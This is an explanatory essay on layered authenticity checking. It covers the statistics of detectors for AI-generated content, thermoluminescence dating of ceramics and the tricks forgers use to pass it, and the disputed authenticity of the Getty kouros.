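# Layered detection of AI-generated content and the lessons of antiquities forgery

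## How checks are combined in stages, and how their errors add up

Layered checking means testing whether an item is genuine by several methods in turn, usually starting with the cheapest. Museums, dealers and collectors check antiquities this way. Generative AI can now produce convincing text, images, sound and video at almost no cost, so online platforms, newsrooms and courts face a similar task with digital files. *A Review of Tools and Technologies to Combat Deepfakes* (Erokhin and Komendantova, 2026) concludes that no single countermeasure is enough against people trying to get past it, and recommends a layered defense. The antiquities trade has longer experience with forgers who learned to pass each layer.

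For an antiquity, the layers are an expert's judgment of style and technique, a study of the object's ownership records (its provenance), and laboratory tests of its materials. Northern Arizona University's *Connoisseurship, Scientific Analysis, and Provenance* explains that the expert often comes first because laboratory tests are costly and often destructive. For a digital file, the layers are statistical detectors that score content for patterns typical of AI output, watermarks (hidden signals added by the generator), cryptographically signed records of the file's origin and edits, and examination by a forensic specialist.

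Checks are layered because the thorough ones cost too much to use on everything. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 files, a few of them fake. It has software that costs one cent per file and often makes mistakes, and a human examiner who charges $200 per file and rarely makes them. In layered triage, the platform runs the software on every file and sends only some to the examiner. Escalation means sending a file to a more expensive check, and clearance means accepting it as genuine without further checks. The software clears most files, so most of the platform's decisions depend on its least accurate check.

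### Error rates and the base rate

A check can err by flagging a genuine item or by missing a fake, so two rates are needed to describe its accuracy. The true-positive rate is the share of fakes that the check flags. The false-positive rate is the share of genuine items that it flags. Medical researchers, who worked out much of the mathematics of combined tests, call the true-positive rate "sensitivity" and use "specificity" for the share of healthy people who test negative.

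Most detectors give each item a score, and the user picks a threshold above which items are flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine items. Researchers often summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it scores a random fake above a random genuine item. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

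AUROC is a poor guide for choosing a first-stage check, because it summarizes performance across all thresholds and a platform has to work at one. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) tested nine detectors of AI-written text. RADAR had a slightly higher AUROC than Binoculars (0.874 versus 0.854), but with each detector's threshold set to flag 1% of human-written texts, Binoculars caught 74% of the AI texts and RADAR caught 24%.

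Neither error rate gives the chance that a flagged item is really fake. That also depends on the base rate, the share of fakes among the items being checked. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, give the standard formula, with *b* for the base rate, TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate:

share of flags that are right = (*b* × TPR) / (*b* × TPR + (1 − *b*) × FPR)

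The base rate can matter more than the quality of the detector. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, considers a detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human ones. If 1% of 10,000 essays are AI-written, it flags 95 of the 100 AI essays and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only 16% of its flags are correct. If half the essays are AI-written, 95% of the same detector's flags are correct.

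Base rates vary widely across the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The figure was 29.5% on .com domains and 5.8% on .gov domains. The same detector's flag is therefore more likely to be a false positive on a government page than on a commercial one.

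A low base rate also makes clearing items look more reliable than it is. Where 2% of items are fake, someone who cleared everything without looking would be right 98% of the time. Jia and colleagues warn that finding no trace of manipulation is not evidence that a file is authentic, since the detector may not have been trained on output from the generator that made it. Art specialists are similarly cautious about works that pass a check. The Art Newspaper notes that period-appropriate materials do not prove that a work is authentic, and that ownership histories are easy to fabricate.

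### Two rules for combining checks

Someone with two checks needs a rule for when they disagree. Under the every-check rule, an item is rejected if any check flags it, while under the one-pass rule, it is rejected only if all the checks flag it. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025) note in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* that if both tests beat guessing, the only efficient choices are these two rules and using one test alone. Any other way of combining two results does worse on one kind of error without doing better on the other.

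Write *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the two true-positive rates and *q*₁ and *q*₂ for the two false-positive rates. If the checks make their errors independently, the combined rates are:

| Rule | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every-check | 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) | 1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂) |
| One-pass | *p*₁ × *p*₂ | *q*₁ × *q*₂ |

Under the every-check rule, a fake escapes only by getting past both checks, so fewer fakes escape. But a false flag from either check is enough to condemn a genuine item, so wrongful condemnations go up. The one-pass rule condemns fewer genuine items but lets more fakes through.

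Triage that escalates only flagged items follows the one-pass rule. An examiner placed behind the software can rescue genuine files that the software flagged by mistake, but can't catch a fake that the software has already cleared. The added layer therefore doesn't make the system harder to fool, although it sounds as if it should.

Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, measured the trade-off with three image detectors on 2,000 AI-generated images and 2,000 photographs:

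| Flags needed to condemn an image | AI images caught | Photographs wrongly condemned |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 95.7% | 20.7% |
| At least two | 69.5% | 1.7% |
| All three | 6.5% | 0% |

The collapse in the bottom row happened because one of the three detectors was poorly suited to these images and caught only 7.5% of the fakes by itself. When all the detectors must agree, the combination can never catch more than the least sensitive one does. The top row's results would also be much worse outside the laboratory, where fakes are rarely half of the total. If only 2% of the images were fake, only about one flag in twelve would be right. Ali cautions that a stricter threshold on a single detector also reduces both false alarms and catches, and that the experiment did not compare the two approaches.

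Working in stages reduces the number of tests needed. Böttcher and colleagues show that the combined error rates stay exactly the same if the second test is given only where it can still change the answer. Under the one-pass rule, *N* items then need *N* × (1 + *b* × *p*₁ + (1 − *b*) × *q*₁) tests instead of 2*N*. Doctors have used this arrangement for years. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, a paper on tropical diseases, explains that in HIV testing everyone usually gets a highly sensitive first test, and only those who test positive get a highly specific second one.

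Staging also saves effort on digital media, but it doesn't improve the checks themselves. *An Agentic ENF Framework for Forensic Video Authentication Against Generative AI* (2026) describes a video checker that runs its computationally heavy detectors only when the lighter ones are inconclusive. This cut the time per clip from 11.3 seconds to 5.1. Accuracy on an unfamiliar set of fakes was 52%, compared with 48% for running every detector, and both are close to chance.

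### A worked example

This example uses the same 100,000 files and assumes that 2,000 of them are synthetic. The cheap detector catches 74% of fakes at a 1% false-positive rate, the figures that Shill and Nandi measured for Binoculars on unaltered text. The examiner catches 95% of fakes at a 0.1% false-positive rate. The examiner's rates, the prices and the base rate are invented for illustration. The example also assumes, for now, that the two checks err independently and that nobody making the fakes knows or cares how the detector works.

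The detector flags 1,480 of the 2,000 fakes and 980 of the 98,000 genuine files. About 60% of its 2,460 flags are right, which is far too few to act on. All the flagged files go to the examiner, who confirms about 1,406 of the fakes and mistakes about one genuine file for a fake. The detector misses 520 fakes and the examiner misses 74, so 594 get through. Running the detector costs 1,000 dollars and the examinations cost 492,000, for a total of 493,000 dollars.

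| Procedure | Fakes caught | Fakes missed | Genuine files condemned | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 1,480 | 520 | 980 | $1,000 |
| Detector, then examiner for flagged files | 1,406 | 594 | 1 | $493,000 |
| Examiner for every file | 1,900 | 100 | 98 | $20,000,000 |
| Every-check rule: examiner for files the detector passes | 1,974 | 26 | 1,077 | $19,509,000 |

Triage costs about a fortieth as much as examining everything and wrongly condemns fewer human-made files than the examiner alone would, but it misses nearly 500 more fakes. The every-check rule misses almost no fakes, but fakes are so rare that the detector passes nearly every file, and the examiner then has to look at nearly all of them.

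Most of the misses happen at the cheap detector stage, so even a perfect examiner would only reduce them from 594 to 520. The platform could instead lower the detector's threshold, as in medicine, where the sensitive test comes first. But each extra percentage point of false positives would send another 980 genuine files to the examiner, costing $196,000.

The 1% false-positive rate in the example may also be too low. Visokay and colleagues ran Binoculars on 1.3 million English-language web pages from before 2022, when almost nothing on the web came from a language model. With a threshold set to flag 1% of human text in a benchmark collection, it flagged 3.0% of these pages. At that rate, the cost in the example rises to about 885,000 dollars, and the share of flags that are correct falls to a third.

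A platform running this system would have trouble measuring how many fakes it misses. The examiner sees only files that the detector flagged, so on those files the detector appears to catch 100% of fakes. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes the general problem that naive estimates of accuracy are biased when only some results of a first test lead to a second test. The platform can find out more by also examining some cleared files, but few of those are fake. A random sample of 1,000 cleared files would cost 200,000 dollars to examine and would contain about five fakes.

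### When the errors are not independent

Multiplying 74% by 95% is valid only if the two checks err independently given the truth. That means the examiner is as likely to catch a fake that the detector flagged as one it missed, and as likely to misjudge a genuine file whether or not the detector flagged it. Two good checks will often agree simply because both respond to fakes, so independence has to be judged by whether they agree more than expected among the fakes alone and among the genuine items alone.

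If the two tests' errors are correlated, the products of their rates need a correction. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, gives the usual form. The combined true-positive rate under the one-pass rule becomes *p*₁ × *p*₂ plus a covariance term, which measures how much more the two tests agree on infected animals than they would by chance. The false-positive rate has its own covariance term.

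Böttcher and colleagues give limits that hold however the detector's and examiner's results depend on each other. In the worked example, these limits put the number of confirmed fakes between 1,380 and 1,480, so the estimate of 1,406 cannot be far off. The number of genuine files wrongly condemned, however, could be anywhere from 0 to 98. It would reach 98 if every genuine file that would mislead the examiner also misled the detector, perhaps because both treat an oddly formal style as a sign of AI. The estimate of one wrongful condemnation therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence.

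Visokay and colleagues tested that assumption on two text detectors. Open Pangram is a classifier trained on labeled examples, while Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. On 1.77 million pages from before 2022, both detectors wrongly flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance, so their false positives were independent. On a benchmark of AI-written text, however, the two sets of flags had a correlation of 0.27, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement, so a text missed by one detector was more likely to be missed by the other.

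Böttcher and colleagues found something similar among nine antibody tests for COVID-19. Pairs of tests agreed on infected people 1.42 times as often as they would have if the tests were independent. For correct negatives the ratio was 0.99, but it could hardly have been far from 1 because the tests had specificities of 95% or more.

This kind of dependence does different damage under the two rules. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that a positively dependent second test becomes more sensitive among items the first test flagged and less sensitive among those it passed. Under the one-pass rule, the second check sees only flagged items, so a shared tendency to miss the same fakes does no extra harm. Under the every-check rule, the second check is meant to catch the fakes that the first one missed, but it is weakest on those fakes.

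Visokay and colleagues found, for example, that Pangram 4, a commercial detector from the same developer as Open Pangram, missed 36% of the benchmark texts that Open Pangram missed, but only 4% of those that Open Pangram caught. By their counts, both detectors missed roughly 290 of the 2,891 AI texts, compared with the 100 or so expected if their errors were independent. They left Pangram 4 out of their statistical model because including it would "count the same evidence twice".

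Checks from different makers can also share a weakness if they depend on the same trace. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) examines a set of five image detectors, three of which rely on faint high-frequency patterns in the pixels. Ordinary lossy compression, such as that caused by reposting a picture, removes those patterns and so weakens all three detectors at once. The images the set got wrong were much more compressed than the ones it got right.

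In the extreme case, two checks depend only on the same trace, and the second adds work but no information. Both will pass a fake that lacks the trace and fail a genuine item that happens to show it. Jia and colleagues recommend grouping signals that share training data, an issuer or a vulnerability, and assessing each group jointly, so that several agreeing outputs from one group are not counted as independent evidence.

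This arithmetic assumes that the makers of the 2,000 fakes don't adapt to the checks. The detector's 74% detection rate applies to texts whose makers did nothing to avoid it. When Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words with synonyms, Binoculars caught 30% of the texts. A forger who learns to pass the one-cent check doesn't need to deceive the examiner, because a file that passes never reaches the 200-dollar examination.

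## Thermoluminescence tests on ceramics and the forgers who learned to pass them

Thermoluminescence (TL) dating estimates how long ago a piece of pottery or porcelain was last fired. Laboratories began using it on works of art in the 1960s, and by the start of this century dealers could hardly sell a costly Chinese ceramic without a TL certificate. Forgers found ways to pass the test, although it measures a physical property that no potter can imitate by skill alone.

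### How the test works

Clay contains traces of uranium, thorium and radioactive potassium, and so does the soil around a buried pot. Their radiation knocks electrons loose inside the clay's quartz crystals, and defects in the crystals trap some of them. More electrons collect over the centuries. Heat releases them, so firing the clay in a kiln empties the traps. When a laboratory later heats a small sample, the electrons trapped since the firing escape and give off a faint blue light, which is brighter in older pieces.

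The laboratory needs two quantities to turn the glow into an age. One is the accumulated dose, the total radiation that the clay has absorbed since its last firing. Technicians find it by giving the sample a known dose from a radioactive source and comparing the two glows. The other is the annual dose, which they estimate from the radioactivity of the clay. Then:

age = accumulated dose / annual dose

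*A Preliminary Investigation on the Identification of Artificial Irradiation* (2025), a study from Jingdezhen Ceramic University, reports an accumulated dose of 2,133.6 milligrays (mGy, a unit of absorbed radiation) in a piece of porcelain whose inscription dates it to the Jiajing reign of the Ming dynasty. At 4.9 mGy a year, the study's average for old Chinese porcelain, that dose would take about 435 years to accumulate, which puts the firing around 1590. The Jiajing reign ended a few decades earlier, having run from 1522 to 1566. (The paper misprints it as 1465–1487, the dates of the Chenghua reign.) The gap is unremarkable because the annual dose is uncertain by 0.9 mGy either way, which allows ages from about 370 to 530 years.

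The annual dose is the main weakness in dating ceramics on the art market. An archaeologist can measure the radioactivity of the soil around a find, but by the time a vase reaches a dealer, usually nobody knows where it was buried. Oxford Authentication's *FAQs*, from the best-known commercial laboratory, gives a margin of ±20% for such pieces, compared with ±6% for controlled excavations. A 20% margin is too wide to distinguish porcelain from the reigns of successive Ming emperors, but it usually separates a Ming vase from a modern copy. The test is less helpful when the copies are old, as with Italian Renaissance pottery, which 19th-century potters imitated in large numbers.

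Porcelain needs a different version of the test. For ordinary pottery, technicians use the fine-grain method, drilling out about 100 milligrams of powder and measuring the glow of its finest grains directly. Porcelain kilns run much hotter and produce mullite, a mineral whose glow overlaps with that of quartz and spoils the reading. Laboratories therefore test porcelain with the pre-dose method, which relies on a glow that quartz gives off at about 110 °C. The more radiation a crystal has absorbed, the more strongly this glow responds to a new dose. Oxford Authentication's *TL (Thermoluminescence) testing process* explains that technicians measure how much the response has grown over the object's lifetime, then how much it grows after a known laboratory dose, and calculate the age from the two.

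### The eye, then the certificate

According to Physics World's *Antique dealers turn to physics* (2002), dealers first inspected ceramics by eye and easily spotted those with the wrong shape or glaze. Better copies passed this inspection, but dealers needed a TL certificate to sell the remaining pieces. Many of the certificates came from Oxford Authentication, which the physicist Doreen Stoneham founded in 1997 after nearly three decades of testing ceramics at Oxford University. In 2002 the company was testing about 3,000 samples a year, almost 90% of them Chinese. A few years later, Smithsonian magazine's *Forensic Science for Antiques* reported 3,000 to 3,500 items a year, 90% of them Chinese.

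The platform in the worked example sent flagged files to its examiner. Ceramics dealers instead followed the every-check rule and sent the laboratory the pieces that had passed their own inspection. Thermoluminescence (TL) was well suited to be the second check because it measures the time since firing, while dealers judge form and glaze. A forger's skill at imitating a glaze from the Tang dynasty (618–907) therefore didn't help in the laboratory.

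Early tests exposed many fakes that visual inspection had missed. *Pottery fakes now easier to detect*, a 1973 newspaper story in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, reported that Oxford's laboratory had found many expensive Tang pieces on the open market to be 20th-century fakes. Three museums also jointly studied ceramics that supposedly came from Hacılar, a Neolithic site in Turkey. Degryse, Shortland and Braekmans (2024), in *Forgeries and Archaeology*, report that the full set of tests identified 48 of 66 objects as forgeries. Most had been fired recently. The pre-dose method, which can reveal a second firing, showed none, which counts against the possibility that a restorer had refired old pots to harden them. Most of the recent pieces also contained a different clay from the excavated ones. The forgers had overlooked a very cheap test as well, since nitric acid easily distinguished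 the chalky crust on genuine pieces from the white clay on the fakes.

Passing a thermoluminescence test could greatly increase an object's value. PBS's *How to Date an Old Horse* (2008) describes an American woman who had samples drilled from under the chin and from the belly of her large Tang-style horse. Oxford Authentication, which charged $400 at the time, estimated that the horse was last fired between 900 and 1,500 years ago. Its insurance value was then about $80,000, whereas a copy would have been worth a few hundred dollars.

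### Old clay where the drill goes

A TL test dates only the clay in the sample. Forgers began setting fragments of old ceramic into new figures where a laboratory was likely to drill, such as the underside of a horse's body or the bottom of the base. Stoneham told PBS that she had found unglazed old shards in otherwise glazed pieces. She said the forgers knew that her staff did not usually drill through glaze, "so they guide our hand, so to speak".

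Porcelain made it easier for forgers to pass the test by attaching an ancient base to a modern piece, because laboratories normally sample only the unglazed base. According to Oxford Authentication, forgers have done this to many pieces and hidden the join under acrylic paint. Acetone dissolves the paint and exposes the join.

Laboratories responded by sampling more points and choosing less obvious ones. If the samples differ in age or type of clay, someone has assembled the object from parts. This is not always fraud, since restorers also repair broken figures with pieces of others, but it means that one date cannot establish the age of the whole object. However, Michel Brent reported in *The Limits of TL*, a 2001 article in *Archaeology* magazine now on the website of the dealer Coup de Foudre, that commercial laboratories generally sampled only two parts of a piece to protect their profits.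 The scientists who ran the laboratories told him that this was too few.

An X-ray examination shows where to drill. Neunteufel (2010), in *Terracotta Artefacts*, recommends computed tomography (CT), which combines X-ray images from all sides into a three-dimensional picture. Materials that absorb X-rays differently appear in different shades of gray, and the scan reveals straight cuts, glued joints and hidden metal or plastic supports.

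### Carved and powdered ceramic

Some forgers carve a valuable-looking sculpture from a worthless piece of ancient fired clay. Every sample the laboratory drills from it will give an ancient date, and a CT scan will show no joins. Neunteufel's solution is to examine the surface under a microscope, because a carved surface differs from one modeled in soft clay before firing.

A forger who grinds old ceramic to powder can model it into any shape but cannot fire the result, since firing would empty the traps and give it a modern date. The powder therefore needs a binder, which in the fakes Neunteufel describes is most often wood glue (polyvinyl acetate) or superglue (cyanoacrylate). A laboratory can soak a drilled sample in solvent and identify the dissolved glue by the infrared light it absorbs. Mineral binders such as cement leave unusual proportions of calcium and silicon. Under an electron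 microscope, glued powder looks like a conglomerate of fragments, while fired clay looks fused, but Neunteufel considers this only supporting evidence.

Neunteufel concludes that laboratories should analyze an object's material before dating it, because a firing date is of little use to a buyer unless the object still has the form in which it left the kiln. In *La thermoluminescence comme prisme de l'étude du faux*, Bouvier (2019) draws on more than ten years of work at the CIRAM laboratory and similarly concludes that TL is necessary but not sufficient, and that the order of the tests is crucial.

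### Artificial irradiation

Since radiation builds up the TL signal, a forger can try to add centuries' worth of signal at once with X-rays or gamma rays. These pass through the whole object, so drilling in more places does not expose the forgery. CT scans and binder tests do not expose it either, because the object is a single piece of fired clay. Physics World reported the practice in 2002. Oxford Authentication describes it as neither easy nor cheap, and says it is done mainly to porcelain. Degryse and colleagues write more cautiously that forgers have "apparently" started to do this and that it is unclear how well it reproduces an early signal, though the rumor has made experts warier of TL dates.

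Part of an old pot's natural radiation dose comes from alpha particles, which uranium and thorium emit inside the clay. Alpha particles travel no more than about a twentieth of a millimeter through quartz, so a forger cannot deliver them to the interior from outside. A new pot that has been artificially irradiated has therefore absorbed almost no alpha dose, which distinguishes it from an old one.

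A laboratory can check pottery for the missing alpha dose by measuring the accumulated dose with two methods. The fine-grain method picks up the alpha contribution, because alpha particles can penetrate the tiny grains completely, while the pre-dose method barely responds to it. The two results should differ in a genuinely old pot. If they are roughly equal, someone has probably irradiated the pot. The difference may not be large, however. *Multi-technique study of He+ micro-irradiation effects on natural quartz crystals* (Guidorzi, Re and colleagues, 2020) reports that alpha particles supplied 17% of the annual dose in an ancient brick from Myanmar.

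Laboratories cannot make this comparison for porcelain because mullite makes the fine-grain result too inaccurate, leaving only the pre-dose result. The best-understood defense against irradiation is therefore unavailable for the material that forgers are said to irradiate most.

Guidorzi and colleagues hoped to see the alpha damage directly. In rocks, alpha particles leave luminous halos in quartz over millions of years. The team searched for similar halos on quartz grains from the brick, which was between about 1,600 and 1,900 years old, but found no clear ones. When they bombarded some of the grains with helium ions to imitate alpha particles, clear marks appeared, but the bombardment delivered at least ten million times as much energy as the brick's natural alpha dose. A couple of thousand years seems too short for visible halos to form.

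*A Preliminary Investigation on the Identification of Artificial Irradiation* looks for other differences between natural and artificial doses. The researchers used five ancient pieces of Jingdezhen porcelain, from the Song to the Qing dynasty, and a modern replica of Yuan dynasty blue-and-white ware. They irradiated samples of the replica with doses equivalent to about 400, 800 and 1,200 years, and the pre-dose test gave results like those of genuinely old pieces, so the age alone could not expose the fake.

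The irradiated replica was still more sensitive to radiation than the ancient pieces, and its glow curve, the graph of light against temperature, was smoother. Its measurements also fell closer to the straight line used in the pre-dose calculation. That line is fitted to three points, each pairing the sample's sensitivity with the increase after a further dose. R-squared measures how closely the points follow the line, with 1 a perfect fit. The researchers classified samples with an R-squared above 0.97 as modern and those below it as ancient. They suggest that heat, light and natural decay disturb a signal that builds up over centuries, while an artificial dose is too recent to have been disturbed.

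That cut-off separates the six objects in the study, but the researchers chose it after seeing those objects and did not test it on others. The differences in sensitivity and smoothness may come from the potters' materials rather than from irradiation, since modern potters tend to use purer and more finely ground materials. The researchers also acknowledge that some forgers use authentic materials and recipes.

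They therefore ran a better-controlled experiment on the Jiajing piece. They split its grains into two portions, heated one to 700 °C to erase the natural signal, and then gave that portion an artificial dose of the same size. The natural portion glowed more weakly and had a noticeably lower R-squared. The paper also describes the natural portion's curve as the smoother of the two, which reverses the pattern in the other samples and may be a slip. The researchers propose the same procedure for any suspect piece. A large difference between the two portions would point to an old object, and a small one to an irradiated fake.

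They call their criteria somewhat subjective and say that a few ancient porcelains behave like modern ones, so any verdict should also be based on style and chemical composition. They also have no way to detect that someone has irradiated a genuinely old piece to make it look older. If a 300-year-old vase receives enough extra radiation to appear 600 years old, its curve and data will be almost identical to those of a real 600-year-old vase.

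It is hard to judge how well commercial laboratories detect irradiation. Neunteufel wrote in 2010 that standard methods could not detect it with certainty, and Guidorzi, Re and colleagues said the same in *He+ Irradiation of Quartz for the Identification of Ceramic Forgeries* (2019). Oxford Authentication says it has developed a way to detect irradiation from its effects on the TL signal, but its public account gives no details or error rates. Degryse and colleagues point out that forgers use published research to work out how to fool the tests, so secrecy may be sensible, but it also prevents buyers from checking the laboratory's claim. Older methods can still help. Gerardy reports in *La datation par thermoluminescence face à la production d’un nouveau type* (2009) that a binocular microscope or an analysis of style can expose fakes made to pass TL.

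*Viscous remanent magnetization authentication method for archaeological artifacts* (Vaknin, Cych and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that uses magnetism instead of radiation. Clay records the Earth's magnetic field as it cools in the kiln. If the object then lies at a different angle for centuries, it slowly gains a second magnetization in the new direction. Gentle heating removes this second magnetization, and the older it is, the higher the temperature needed. A computer simulation set the threshold for objects over 1,000 years old at 112 °C. All 19 ancient samples were above this threshold and all 26 modern ones were below it.

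This is stronger evidence than the R-squared cut-off because the threshold came from a simulation rather than the samples, although with so few samples an error rate of one in ten remains possible. In principle, the method should catch irradiated fakes, which lack the slow second signal, and powdered ones, which lack a strong signal from the kiln. The team has yet to show this on either kind of fake, since the modern samples were ordinary fired pottery and clay seal impressions. The age limit also excludes Yuan and Ming porcelain, which Oxford Authentication names among the targets of irradiation, though a Tang horse is old enough to test.

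### Forged certificates, and the certificate as a target

Some forgers faked the laboratory's certificate instead of having the piece tested. Brent wrote that on three occasions dealers in Bamako, Mali, showed him fake terracottas with apparently fake certificates from Europe's largest commercial laboratories. Stoneham told Physics World that people were forging certificates but "not doing it very successfully". A buyer can expose a forged certificate by asking the laboratory whether it issued it.

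A genuine certificate for a misleading sample is more dangerous than a forged certificate because the laboratory will confirm it, much as a valid digital signature can accompany a false claim. The laboratory also depends on whoever took the sample, since TL can date a powder but cannot show which object it came from. Oxford Authentication had about 50 representatives authorized to take samples, and in the case of the Tang-style horse, the owner sent in the clay herself. Brent had no reason to doubt the representatives' honesty, but noted that dealers were capable of bribing experts and that laboratory directors refused to discuss the possibility.

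All this suggests that forgers began targeting the certificate itself. Irradiating a vase or putting an old shard under a ceramic horse's belly helps the piece pass the test but does not improve its appearance. *Beating the forger* (Stoneham and Stoneham, 2010) likewise describes "determined efforts to beat the physics-based tests". Forging certificates is also worthwhile only because buyers trust the real ones.

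These accounts don't show how often the tricks succeed, because none includes a count of the fakes that passed, and a laboratory has no direct way to count the ones it missed. Much of the evidence also comes from people who sell tests, including Stoneham and Neunteufel. Stoneham told PBS that 92% of the pieces she tested were either consistent with their supposed age or modern. This is not an accuracy rate, because a new horse with a Tang shard where the sample was taken would count among the 92%.

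Stoneham did not think TL was enough by itself. Ideally, she told PBS, an object would also have a CT scan or X-ray, an analysis of its pigments and a test for organic materials. Dealers did not always want these, partly because of the cost and partly because any of them "can throw up doubts on the piece". A dealer who already had a certificate could only lose by ordering another test, so forgers often had to pass just one laboratory test, and they knew it would be TL.

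## The Getty kouros, where style, papers and laboratory tests disagreed

The J. Paul Getty Museum in California spent years testing a marble statue and consulted dozens of experts, but never established whether it was ancient. The statue is a kouros, a standing nude youth of a type that Greek sculptors carved mainly in the sixth century BC. If genuine, it dates from about 530 BC.

### The offer and the purchase

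Gianfranco Becchina, a dealer in Basel, offered the statue to the J. Paul Getty Museum, where it arrived in seven pieces in September 1983. Marion True, later the museum's curator of antiquities, tells its history in *The Getty Kouros Colloquium* (1993). According to the accompanying papers, a Geneva doctor named Jean Lauffenburger had owned it since the 1930s. True asked why nobody had reassembled an almost complete figure in fifty years.

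The papers were photocopies of letters to Lauffenburger. One, dated 1952, carried the name of Ernst Langlotz, a leading scholar of Archaic Greek sculpture, and compared the statue to a famous kouros from Anavyssos. The archaeologist David Gill points out on his blog Looting Matters (2008) that the story had a precedent, since the Anavyssos kouros had surfaced in Paris in 1937.

More than thirty experts inspected the statue, according to Brodie's *Getty Kouros* (2012). Some had reservations about its proportions and mixture of styles, but the Los Angeles Times' *The Anatomy of a Controversy* reports that most scholarly opinion was favorable. Laboratory tests seemed to confirm the statue's authenticity, and the Getty bought it in January 1985. The museum did not disclose the price, even in its own volume on the case, and published figures range from nearly $9 million to $12 million. The best-supported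 figure is $9.5 million, which Brodie gives. Artnet's *Artful Tom, a Memoir*, by Thomas Hoving, a former director of the Metropolitan Museum of Art, reports that the same figure appeared in leaked museum documents.

### The magnesium argument

Most sculptors' marble is calcite, or calcium carbonate, but the kouros is mainly dolomite, which also contains magnesium. The geologist Norman Herz traced the stone to the Aegean island of Thasos, which had quarries in antiquity. This fits an ancient statue, but a modern forger could also have obtained marble there.

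The surface seemed more informative. Analysis by another geologist, Stanley Margolis, pointed to a layer of calcite between 0.01 and 0.05 millimeters thick on top of the dolomite. Groundwater can produce such a layer by dissolving dolomite and carrying off the magnesium, which geologists call dedolomitization:

CaMg(CO₃)₂ (dolomite) → CaCO₃ (calcite, left behind) + Mg²⁺ + CO₃²⁻ (washed away)

The argument for authenticity was that a forger could not have made the statue's calcite layer, because the layer came from a loss of magnesium that took centuries in nature and that nobody could speed up.

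Margolis and William Showers tried to speed up the formation of a calcite layer in an experiment they describe in *Marble*, a conference volume edited by True and Podany (1990). For nine months they circulated solutions resembling soil water and groundwater over crystals of Thasian dolomite. The solutions etched the crystals but produced no calcite layer, not even a microscopic one. In the same volume Richard Newman, a scientist at Boston's Museum of Fine Arts, called compact layers of this kind "very unlikely to be reproducible artificially". He had found them on several ancient dolomite sculptures, although two others had none.

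The experiment showed that the process was slow under conditions like those in the ground. A forger could use other chemicals, and Margolis and Showers themselves advised against relying on any single method to authenticate a sculpture.

### Doubts about style, forged letters and a second torso

Doubts about the style began before the Getty bought the statue. Federico Zeri, an art historian on the museum's board, opposed buying it. Evelyn Harrison, a specialist in Greek sculpture, saw it in January 1985 and thought it somehow looked new. The features also seemed to come from different periods. True compares the wiglike hair to statues from around 600 BC, the hands to one from the second quarter of the sixth century, and the feet to work from the third quarter.

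The evidence against the ownership papers was clearer. When the museum asked for the original letters, it learned that they had disappeared. A German expert in typewriters and postal codes then found that the photocopies were composites. The letterhead on the 1952 Langlotz letter had a postal code that did not exist until 1972, and according to Gill, the 1955 letterhead of a supposed restorer listed a bank account opened in 1963. Hoving, who was publicly feuding with the museum, wrote that one of its curators had discovered the false Langlotz signature by spring 1986, months before the statue went on display.

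Checking a postal code costs far less than analyzing marble, and the museum could have done it before paying. But forged papers are weak evidence that a statue is modern, because someone selling a recently looted original also needs a false history. Gill lists four ancient vases, all said to come from old collections, that American museums acquired and later gave up to Italy. The Getty at least tested its statue, whereas Bolton Museum in England relied on a forged ownership history and accepted the Amarna Princess, a modern fake, without laboratory tests.

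In April 1990 the scholar Jeffrey Spier told True that he had found proof that the kouros was a fake. He had seen a photograph of a smaller marble torso with similar shoulders, chest and hands. According to market gossip, a sculptor in Rome had carved both figures from one block. True went to Basel to see the torso, which was undoubtedly modern, and the Getty bought it that August to study. The museum also took the kouros off display and, as True told the Los Angeles Times, set out to prove that it was a fake.

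The comparison did not prove it. Both figures were carved from Thasian dolomite, but not from the same block and probably not from the same quarry. The torso had marks from power tools and a surface made by a simple acid bath, while the kouros had neither. Hoving guessed that the torso was a trial piece for the larger statue. But True gives the torso's reported date as 1984 or 1985, after the kouros had reached California, and suggests that the forger may have copied the kouros from photographs.

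### What was actually on the surface

The Los Angeles Times reported that a laboratory reproduced dedolomitization in 1991, so the claim that nobody could do it was no longer true. The success may have been modest, since more than a decade later Newman wrote in *An Overview of Current Scientific Research on Stone Sculpture* that no laboratory had induced the process "to more than a minor extent". A thick layer of calcite might therefore still be good evidence of long burial.

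Frank Preusser of the Getty Conservation Institute reported in the colloquium volume that the surface layer on the kouros was mostly calcium oxalate, with smaller amounts of calcite and soil rich in iron oxide. Some accounts, including Brodie's and The Art Newspaper's *The Getty Kouros* (1992), still describe a surface that has lost its magnesium, but the museum's own volume explicitly corrects this.

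It is less clear how the mistake happened. Calcite and calcium oxalate both contain calcium and no magnesium, so someone who measured only those elements could confuse the two. But the earlier report said that X-ray diffraction, which identifies crystal structures, had also confirmed calcite. Norbert Baer, a conservation scientist at New York University, told the colloquium that he found this hard to understand.

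Calcium oxalate forms when oxalic acid reacts with marble. Lichens growing on stone produce the acid, and artists and forgers use it to clean stone, so the new identification was compatible with either origin. Preusser's team could make oxalate layers with acid baths but could not match the complex microscopic structure of the statue's crust. Jerry Podany, the museum's antiquities conservator, described more than 200 attempts with acids, soils, clays, gases and plant and animal compounds, some lasting months. None passed close inspection, although the team easily reproduced the surface of the fake torso.

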